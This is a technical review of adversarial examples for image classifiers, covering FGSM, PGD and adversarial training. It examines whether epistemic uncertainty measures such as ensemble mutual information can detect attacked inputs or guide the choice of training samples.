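# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in adversarial robustness: detecting attacked inputs and choosing training samples

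## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the two kinds of uncertainty

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers on inputs altered to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and output a probability for each class on a fixed list. Uncertainty estimation, a separate field, aims to give each prediction a number for how doubtful it is. Researchers in that field usually divide the doubt into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having learned too little about an input, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. Researchers have tried to use this split to detect attacked inputs and to decide which training samples should get the extra effort that training a robust model requires.

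### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly and added a pattern too faint to see. GoogLeNet then classified the altered photograph as a gibbon.

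*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) dates the first work on fooling classifiers to 2004, when researchers got e-mails past spam filters by editing the text. An attacker in that literature could change every character. The new finding around 2014, when the term "adversarial example" appeared, was that an attacker needed to change very little.

Researchers usually define a "slight" change with a perturbation budget, which consists of a norm (a rule for measuring the size of a change) and a maximum size. Three norms are common. $L_0$ counts the altered pixels. $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between two images, treated as lists of numbers. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number, so limiting it restricts how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels change. Digital images typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a typical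 $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

A budget only roughly captures whether a person would notice a change. Most viewers would miss a one-pixel sideways shift of a picture, but the shift exceeds a small $L_\infty$ budget wherever the picture has a sharp edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use $L_\infty$ and leave richer notions of similarity to future research. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, find no precise definition of an adversarial example in the literature, and the version they consider most common also requires the network to give the wrong class a high score. The broader definition above has no confidence requirement, so it also includes attacks that only just change the predicted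 class.

### Two standard attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker has complete access to the network, including its weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts), and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ with respect to the input $x$. The loss measures how wrong the network is on $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The gradient shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss.

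The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every input value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, with a fresh gradient at each step, and a projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget $\mathcal{S}$ whenever a step overshoots it:

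$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why changes this small matter by considering a unit that multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average magnitude $m$ and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. The limit per pixel stays the same as images get larger, but the shift grows with $n$, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values.

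Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack with a fixed budget. Clean accuracy is the same measure on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the model. PGD searches for the worst perturbation but may miss it, and adding a second attack to the test can lower the figure but never raise it. Robust accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on what the model would achieve against the best possible attacker. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that several defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 turned out to rely on gradient masking, which hid or scrambled the gradients that attacks such as PGD need, and that other attacks soon got round them.

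### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it during training. Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Mądry and colleagues write the adversarial version as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

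Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution and $\delta$ is a perturbation within the budget $\mathcal{S}$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that most increases the loss for a given image and weights. The trainer then solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep even this worst-case loss small. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, replaces the images with the attacked versions while keeping the original labels, and updates the weights as usual. Each update changes the network, so the next batch needs new attacks.

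This formula guarantees that no allowed attack can succeed if the loss is small for every perturbation in the budget. But the guarantee needs the true inner maximum, and PGD gives only a good estimate of it. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find a perturbation with much higher loss than those PGD finds. Their experiments restarting PGD from many random points support this, but can't rule out an isolated perturbation with higher loss somewhere in the budget.

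The first drawback of adversarial training is the amount of computation it requires. With a ten-step attack, each weight update takes ten gradient computations to build the examples and an eleventh to adjust the weights, compared with one in ordinary training. FGSM needs only one to build its examples, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) connects that speed with its use in adversarial training, where every training image has to be attacked. Researchers have also looked for substitutes for PGD training that take less computation, and *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) proposes one. Robust networks also need to be considerably larger than networks that only classify clean images, which further increases the computation.

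The second drawback is lower accuracy on clean inputs. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues knew of no model that resisted adversarial examples and also kept state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs, and some loss of clean accuracy is still usual. The loss isn't inevitable, since their own adversarially trained network made slightly fewer mistakes on clean handwritten digits than its ordinary counterpart.

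### The two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the distinction by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may answer fifty-fifty both times. Their uncertainty about the word is epistemic because they could remove it by checking a dictionary, whereas their uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because no information available before the toss would remove it.

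Aleatoric uncertainty, like the doubt about the coin toss, comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty, like the doubt about "kichwa", comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Many authors also call epistemic uncertainty "model uncertainty", but Hüllermeier and Waegeman use that phrase only for doubt about which type of model to use.

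*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives the standard illustration for images, using a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, footpath and so on. The network's aleatoric uncertainty is high along the outlines of objects and on distant objects. According to the book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), it is high along outlines because people who label training images by hand tend to make mistakes there, so the network has learned from conflicting labels. Epistemic uncertainty is high on a stretch of footpath that the network fails to segment, apparently because it had seen no similar paving in training.

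Under the definition in *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two uncertainties together, someone who knows the true probability of every label for an input has no epistemic uncertainty about that input. If those probabilities are spread over several classes, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

Whether uncertainty counts as reducible, and so as epistemic rather than aleatoric, depends on how one sets up the problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes may overlap when a model uses one feature of each object but separate cleanly when it uses two. Adding a feature can therefore lower aleatoric uncertainty, but it also tends to raise epistemic uncertainty because the model has more to learn.

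Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a harder case in which every training input is of type A and the labels of type A are fair coin flips. A hidden bit, independent of those flips, determines the label of type B. More samples of A, however many, leave the uncertainty about B's label unchanged, while a single sample of B removes it. This uncertainty is epistemic by the test above, since anyone who knew the bit would have none. Young concludes that it makes sense to call an uncertainty reducible only relative to some way of collecting data. Attacked inputs resemble type B in that an ordinary training set does not contain them and adversarial training adds them.

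*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that researchers have applied the label "epistemic" to mathematically different quantities, some based on how dense the training data are near an input, some on information and some on variance. Two papers that both report epistemic uncertainty may therefore be reporting different quantities.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

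A single network's class probabilities don't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They are also an unreliable measure of the total. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) explain in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that a network can give some class a probability close to 1 for an input far from all its training data.

Comparing the predictions of several models that all fit the training data can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If each model is confident but they predict different classes, the training data don't determine the class, and the uncertainty is epistemic. If they all give the same fifty-fifty answer, it is aleatoric. Formulas based on entropy quantify both patterns. Two methods are most widely used to obtain several plausible models without too much computation.

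Monte Carlo dropout estimates model uncertainty from a single network. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off random units at each training step so that the network does not fit its training data too closely. Users normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network $T$ times with different units switched off, average the $T$ predictions, and use their spread as a measure of model uncertainty. They justify this with a mathematical argument that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible model by how well it accounts for the data. The method works on any network trained with dropout, without retraining, but requires $T$ predictions per input instead of one.

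Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, build a deep ensemble by training several networks on the whole training set and averaging their predicted probabilities. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the data in a different random order. The paper recommends five networks by default and uses the disagreement among them to estimate epistemic uncertainty. It also includes adversarial training with FGSM as an optional step to smooth the predictions around each training point.

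Both methods use a sample of models to represent all the models that the data allow, which can be misleading. For networks that fit their training data exactly, Young derives a formula for the variance across an ensemble. This variance depends on the scale of the random starting weights, which the engineer chooses, and the formula does not include the true epistemic uncertainty.

### AUROC and three questions

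A detector can flag every input whose uncertainty score is above a chosen threshold. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold and report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. Suppose three attacked images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacked image scores higher in seven of the nine possible attacked-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

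An AUROC does not reflect how rare attacks are. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacked inputs and flags 5% of clean ones will catch nine attacks among 10,000 inputs and raise about 500 false alarms. The AUROC also depends on which inputs the researcher chose as the negative cases, which matters for the second question below.

1. Do attacked inputs show high epistemic uncertainty? The hope that they do rests on the idea that attacks push an input away from the region where natural images lie, into territory where the model has learned little.
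2. Does that separate them from natural errors, meaning misclassifications of inputs that nobody has tampered with? Smith and Gal give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. A score that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty will flag it as an attack, and a purely epistemic score should not. But a model can also go wrong on an untouched image because it has seen nothing like it, and then the epistemic score would be high as well.
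3. Does uncertainty show which training samples to spend effort on? Goodfellow and colleagues already compared adversarial training to active learning, in which a model requests labels for new points, except that here the label comes from the nearby original image and not from a person. Active-learning systems commonly pick the points with high epistemic uncertainty. Whether the same rule picks the right samples to attack, when every attack costs several gradient computations, is a separate matter from whether it detects attacks.

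## How a classifier's uncertainty is split into two parts

The standard formulas take a set of plausible models, such as the members of a deep ensemble, and compare the entropy of their averaged prediction with the entropies of their separate predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction $p$ spreads its probability over $K$ classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is 0.693. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits, where one bit is 0.693 nats.

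### The entropy decomposition

In the Bayesian treatment, the training data $\mathcal{D}$ give a distribution $p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})$ over the weights $\omega$, called the posterior. Each setting of the weights makes its own prediction $p_\omega$ for an input $x$, and averaging these predictions over the posterior gives $\bar p$. The decomposition is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(p_\omega)\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(\omega; y \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

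Predictive entropy stands for the total uncertainty. Expected entropy stands for the aleatoric part, on the reasoning that if somebody revealed the right weights, the only doubt left would be the doubt inside that one model's prediction. Mutual information is the remainder. Writing out the two entropies, and using the fact that $\bar p_k$ is the average of $p_{\omega,k}$, shows what the remainder measures:

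$$H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(p_\omega)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\Big[\sum_k p_{\omega,k} \log \frac{p_{\omega,k}}{\bar p_k}\Big]$$

The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Mutual information is therefore the average KL divergence of the models' predictions from their pooled prediction, and it is zero exactly when all the models predict the same distribution.

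Nobody can average over every possible setting of a large network's weights, so in practice $T$ sampled models with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_T$ replace the posterior:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \hat I = H(\hat p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Here $T$ counts the passes in Monte Carlo dropout or the networks in a deep ensemble.

Three inputs show how the quantities behave. Suppose there are two classes and two equally plausible models, each of which predicts a pair of probabilities.

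| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| C | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Each model gives input A a 50/50 prediction, but on input B the models make confident predictions that conflict. The averaged prediction is 50/50 for both inputs, so their predictive entropy is the same. Mutual information is higher for input B because it measures how much the models disagree.

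Expected entropy is never negative, so mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information must therefore be low whenever the averaged prediction is confident. If an attacker gets all the sampled models to make the same confident mistake, all three scores are low, as they are for input C.

### What a label would reveal about the weights

Mutual information is symmetric in its two variables. The formula above computes it as the reduction in doubt about the label $y$ from learning the weights, so it is also the expected reduction in doubt about the weights from learning the label. Smith and Gal use this second reading to argue that mutual information is epistemic. If learning a new point's label would greatly reduce doubt about the weights, the training data had left the weights poorly determined at that point.

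For input B, each model has probability 0.5 of being the right one before the label is seen, so the entropy over the two models is 0.693 nats. If the label is class 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability of model 1 to 0.99, because model 1 gave class 1 a probability of 0.99 and model 2 gave it 0.01. The entropy then drops to 0.056 nats. Class 2 gives the same drop in favour of model 2. The label therefore provides 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637 nats of information about which model is right, as in the table. For inputs A and C, both models give the label the same probability, so seeing it doesn't change either model's probability of being right.

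On this reading, a label can at most reveal which of the $T$ models is right, so the epistemic estimate cannot exceed $\log T$. This limit is 1.61 nats for five networks, whereas the predictive entropy of a 1,000-class problem can reach 6.91 nats. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the computation needed for training usually keeps ensembles at five to ten networks. They expect such a small sample to systematically miss less probable predictions and to harm the epistemic estimate most.

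### Variance as a substitute for mutual information

Several early papers on detecting attacks used a simpler score, the variance of the softmax outputs. (Softmax is the last step of a classifier, which turns its raw scores into probabilities.) The score takes the variance of the $T$ sampled probabilities for each class and averages it over the classes:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(p_{t,k}-\hat p_k\big)^2$$

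Smith and Gal call this measure ad hoc but show why it works. They write the mutual information as

$$\hat I = \sum_k \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,k}\log p_{t,k} - \hat p_k \log \hat p_k\Big)$$

and replace each $\log p$ with $p - 1$, the first term of its Taylor series around $p = 1$. Every $p \log p$ becomes $p^2 - p$. The linear terms cancel, since the average of $p_{t,k}$ over the samples is $\hat p_k$, and what remains is

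$$\hat I \approx \sum_k \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,k}^2 - \hat p_k^2\Big) = K\hat\sigma^2$$

For input B, each probability differs from its mean by 0.49, so the variance is 0.240 per class and the sum is 0.480, compared with an exact value of 0.637. Both measures are zero for A and C.

The replacement is rough for small probabilities: $\log 0.01$ is −4.61, while $0.01 - 1$ is −0.99. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy itself around the averaged prediction and get a version that divides each class's variance by its mean:

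$$\hat I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{\hat p_k}$$

On input B this also comes to 0.480, because both means are 0.5. The two approximations differ more for unlikely classes. Suppose one model gives a class a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.039, with the rest going to a second class. The exact mutual information is 0.0117. Dividing by the mean gives 0.0092, but the plain variance sum gives only 0.0007. A probability with mean $\mu$ cannot have a variance above $\mu(1-\mu)$, so even a large relative disagreement about an unlikely class adds little to the variance sum.

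The weighted version can also be inaccurate for probabilities near zero, where the curvature of the entropy becomes very large. Toure and Stephens suggest using the skewness of the sampled probabilities to flag inputs where the approximation is unreliable. This check can miss cases such as input B, whose symmetric samples have zero skewness even though the approximation is a quarter too low. The label "epistemic" fits softmax variance about as well as it fits mutual information, since both measure disagreement and are zero without it, but the two can rank inputs differently.

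### Dirichlet models

Sampling models requires running many predictions or training many networks. Evidential models avoid this by using a single network that outputs a distribution over possible predictions. As Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) describe in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, evidential classifiers use a Dirichlet distribution, for which both parts of the decomposition have closed-form expressions.

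A Dirichlet distribution over $K$ class probabilities has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. With $\alpha_0$ as their sum, the average prediction is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, and $\alpha_0$ controls how tightly the plausible predictions cluster around that average. The expected entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = -\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_k+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\big)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which standard numerical libraries provide. Subtracting this from the entropy of the average prediction gives the mutual information.

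With two classes, the parameters (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give a 50/50 prediction. With (50, 50), the plausible predictions are concentrated near 50/50, so the expected entropy is 0.688 and the mutual information is 0.005, close to the values for input A. With (1, 1), every split between the classes is equally plausible, so the expected entropy falls to 0.500 and the mutual information rises to 0.193. Parameters below 1 push the plausible predictions towards the two extremes, as in input B.

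An evidential model saves computation, but Toure and Stephens object that the method imposes a strong assumption about the shape of the distribution. The training data also gives a label for each image but no target value for $\alpha_0$, so the training objective has to determine how large $\alpha_0$ should be. The epistemic part is therefore another learned output, while in an ensemble it at least reflects actual disagreement between networks.

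Mucsányi and colleagues found that evidential networks were considerably better than the other methods at predicting which of their own classifications were wrong. However, this task tests total uncertainty, and the networks were also less accurate. Their advantage disappeared when the task was to abstain on doubtful images and classify the rest well.

### Nine measures for the same input

Mutual information is one choice among several. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, start from the quantity they would ideally compute, the cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction, $p$, and the true model, $p^*$:

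$$\mathrm{CE}(p\,;p^*) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The entropy is the aleatoric part and the KL divergence is the epistemic part. Nobody knows the true model, so one has to choose how to approximate it, as well as which model makes the prediction. Each choice has the same three options, giving nine measures in total: one particular model, the average of the models, or every plausible model in turn, weighted by its posterior probability.

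Applying the grid to input B shows how much the epistemic part depends on the choice. Model 1 is the particular model that predicts, and model 2 is the particular model that approximates the truth. The last three columns give the epistemic part in nats.

| What predicts | Aleatoric part | Truth: one model | Truth: the average | Truth: every model in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.056 | 4.503 | 0.637 | 2.252 |
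| The average | 0.693 | 1.614 | 0 | 1.614 |
| Every model in turn | 0.056 | 2.252 | 0.637 | 2.252 |

The usual mutual information is in the bottom row, under "the average". In the row above, the average both makes the prediction and approximates the truth, so the epistemic part is zero for every input and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Inputs A and C have an epistemic part of zero in every cell because their models agree. The measures therefore differ only in how they score disagreement, and the epistemic part for B ranges from 0 to 4.5 nats. Using the average to approximate the truth is the only option that guarantees a finite value. The KL divergence becomes infinite if the model approximating the truth assigns zero probability to a class to which the predicting model assigns a positive probability.

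The aleatoric part depends only on which model makes the predictions. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore treat aleatoric uncertainty as a property of that model, although it is usually defined as ambiguity in the data. Their experiments favour matching the measure to the predicting model, at least on inputs that resemble the training data. A paper that reports "epistemic uncertainty" should therefore give the formula and state which model is deployed. A system that classifies with a single network but scores its inputs with an ensemble's mutual information takes its classifier from one row of the grid and its uncertainty measure from another.

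### Whether mutual information measures ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance. Take two classes and let $\theta$ be the unknown probability of the first. The conventional way to represent knowing nothing is a belief spread evenly over all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1. One would expect this belief to have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, but its mutual information is 0.28 bits and its expected entropy is 0.72 bits. (This is the same belief as the Dirichlet pair (1, 1), with the values in different units.) The decomposition thus attributes most of the uncertainty to the data, even though the belief represents knowing nothing.

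The maximum of 1 bit occurs when belief is split equally between $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$, as it nearly is for input B. Yet somebody with that belief still knows that the label isn't random.

Another example in the paper compares two beliefs of equal width, one spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other from 0.45 to 0.85. The learner seems equally well informed about $\theta$ in both cases, but the epistemic score changes with the location. The change is small, since the formula gives 0.039 bits for the first belief and 0.043 for the second, where the paper prints 0.08.

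Spreading a belief out around a fixed mean can only raise mutual information, because entropy is concave. Wimmer and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim, among their other criticisms, that mutual information can fail to grow in this case. Their example moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it does not meet the condition that the mean stays the same.

The paper acknowledges that the remaining objections leave the mathematics intact. Mutual information correctly measures how much one label would reveal about the model. A single label reveals little to somebody who considers every $\theta$ possible, so mutual information is low exactly where ignorance is greatest.

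The paper also questions whether the two parts should add up to the total. A learner with no data should have maximal total uncertainty and maximal epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, as they do here, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the labels are noisy. Conversely, input A's expected entropy is at the maximum of 0.693, so the formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty, even if both models predict 50/50 only because their training data had nothing like that image.

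Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then measured these scores on unfamiliar inputs, in this case random polygons. They compared a deep ensemble with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution over weights around one trained network and samples from it. Total uncertainty was higher on the polygons with both methods. Nearly all of the increase was epistemic with the Laplace approximation, while both parts rose with the ensemble. The images and the formula were the same, so the difference came from how each method generates its plausible models.

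High mutual information is therefore good evidence that the sampled models disagree. Low mutual information is weaker evidence that epistemic uncertainty is low, because the models may agree only because they share the same gaps in what they learned.

### How strongly the two estimates correlate

In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, the two scores mostly rose and fell together, which one would not expect if they measured different things. The tests covered twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. When the correlation is that high, the two scores put images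 in nearly the same order, so a detector gains little from choosing one over the other.

Some of this correlation comes from the data. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a model has also learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this unavoidable share at 0.45 or less by correlating the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators, and they attribute the rest to the formulas. But annotator disagreement is a noisy measure, so the 0.45 limit could easily be too low. When tested as measures of aleatoric uncertainty, the estimates from nearly all the benchmarked methods correlate with annotator disagreement at only 0.37 to 0.46.

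Their more persuasive evidence is that two of the scores, the Mahalanobis score and the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction, had a correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from the typical features of each class. It detected artificially corrupted images better than the other methods, and its scores had no correlation with annotator disagreement. However, it was also the only method tuned on those corruptions, and its lead vanished at the next level of severity.

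De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues reply directly in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024, version of February 2026). They argue that if the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties in a dataset correlate, valid estimates of them must correlate too, so a high correlation does not prove that the split has failed. The argument is sound, but it does not show that the true correlation on ImageNet is close to 0.78.

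They propose a different test, orthogonality, which requires that changing one kind of uncertainty leave the estimate of the other unchanged. In one experiment, they retrain the models on between 1% and 100% of the training data, which should change only the epistemic estimate. In a second, they shuffle a growing share of the training labels, which should change only the aleatoric estimate. In both, they correlate the average estimates with the fall in accuracy.

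A deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet passed half of this test. Its epistemic score, mutual information, closely followed the amount of training data and hardly responded to label noise (correlation 0.015). Its aleatoric score, expected entropy, followed label noise almost perfectly but also changed with the amount of data (correlation 0.947). The result did not hold for a CIFAR-10 ensemble whose members all started from the same ImageNet-trained weights. In that ensemble, both unwanted correlations exceeded 0.9 and the epistemic estimates were very small. Mucsányi and colleagues had used pretrained networks for ImageNet in their benchmark, and de Jong and colleagues suggest that this may be why its ImageNet results differed from its CIFAR-10 results.

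This is the best support so far for calling mutual information "epistemic" when it comes from an ensemble trained from scratch. The main limitation is that the test uses averages over a whole dataset, while a detector has to judge individual images. De Jong and colleagues state that passing the test may not be sufficient for individual images.

The size of the epistemic part also depends on how the models are built and trained. *JUCAL* notes that training each ensemble member on a different resample of the data makes the members more diverse and so raises the estimate, and that batch size, learning rate and dropout rate also affect it. Engineers usually choose these settings without considering diversity. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, discuss epistemic collapse, in which the epistemic part shrinks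 towards zero as networks get larger. They trained 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods to outline structures in medical images. Ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best, measured by whether the theoretically appropriate score did better at each task. Because network size and training choices affect the estimate, a mutual information of 0.1 in one model and 0.3 in another doesn't show that the second model has learned less.

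### A test against known answers

All of these studies infer the true uncertainties indirectly. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built tasks where they could calculate the true uncertainties. They took inputs from 13 real data tables, drew random functions from a known distribution, and generated the target values from those functions plus known noise. Because they had chosen the distribution, they could work out exactly which functions remained plausible after a given training sample. The targets are numbers rather than classes, so they measured uncertainty with variances instead of entropies.

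Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The evidential network was one of the two worst methods.

Their main definition of epistemic uncertainty includes both the spread of the functions that remain plausible and the gap between the average of those functions and the model's actual prediction. Every method tracked the spread better than it tracked the two combined. A bias that all the sampled models share increases the gap but not their disagreement. Input C would be an example if both models were wrong.

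The results partly support the argument that valid estimates can correlate. The true aleatoric uncertainty and the true spread had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The two estimates correlated at 0.36 for a deep ensemble and 0.50 for Monte Carlo dropout, both fairly close to the true figure. If epistemic uncertainty also includes the gap, both methods' estimates correlated more strongly than the true values. Estimates could also have about the right correlation and still be inaccurate. These were regression tasks on tabular data, so the results don't establish the right correlation for ImageNet.

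Wizgall and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of judging an epistemic score by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. They trained models on white wines and used the epistemic score to pick out red ones. A deep ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.968, but red wines are far from white wines in the measured properties, and a simple distance measure did slightly better. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the ensemble fell to 0.666 but still ranked first. The two methods with the most accurate epistemic estimates on white wine scored 0.547 and 0.534. A classifier trained to separate the two wines scored 0.954 on the same matched samples, which shows that they could still be told apart.

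Good detection is therefore poor evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty, and a score that measures it accurately may still detect poorly. The matched comparison is probably more relevant to attacked images, because the perturbation budget keeps them close to their originals, but this experiment included no attacked images.

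## Why attacked inputs might raise model uncertainty

The case for detecting attacks through epistemic uncertainty combines a claim about where attacked images lie with a claim about how models behave there. An early version appears in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017): if adversarial images lie outside the distribution of the training data, a Bayesian network should be more uncertain about them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

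1. Adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the thin region of input space that contains natural inputs.
2. An ideal Bayesian model has high epistemic uncertainty off the manifold.
3. Practical approximations such as Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles do too.
4. Making an input adversarial does not itself lower the measured uncertainty.

The argument depends on the last premise because an attacker searches for a point where the model is wrong, rather than picking a random point off the manifold. This search may favour points where the model is also confident.

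### Leaving the data manifold

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space with 784 dimensions, and nearly all points in that space look like static. Pictures of a handwritten 3 differ in relatively few ways, such as slant, thickness and position, so they lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. Serban and colleagues describe the usual picture, in which moving along this surface gives other versions of the same digit and moving to a different surface can change the class. Smith and Gal build on the hypothesis that attacked images lie off all such surfaces, in regions where the training data do not constrain how the model extrapolates.

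Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* on a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. After attacking 1,000 test images with PGD, they searched for the closest image they could generate with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original test image, so the distance from an attacked image to the manifold was about equal to the size of the perturbation, meaning the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Results were similar on real handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

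This is good evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but almost any change to the pixels should be at nearly a right angle to it. If the manifold has ten dimensions, a random direction in a 784-dimensional space has on average only 10/784, or 1.3%, of its squared length along the manifold. Faint random noise also takes an image off the manifold but rarely changes the predicted class. Leaving the manifold is therefore not enough to make an image adversarial, and a score that measured only distance from the manifold would flag noisy images along with attacked ones. The attacks also had an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, about ten times the common 8/255. A smaller budget keeps the image correspondingly closer to the manifold.

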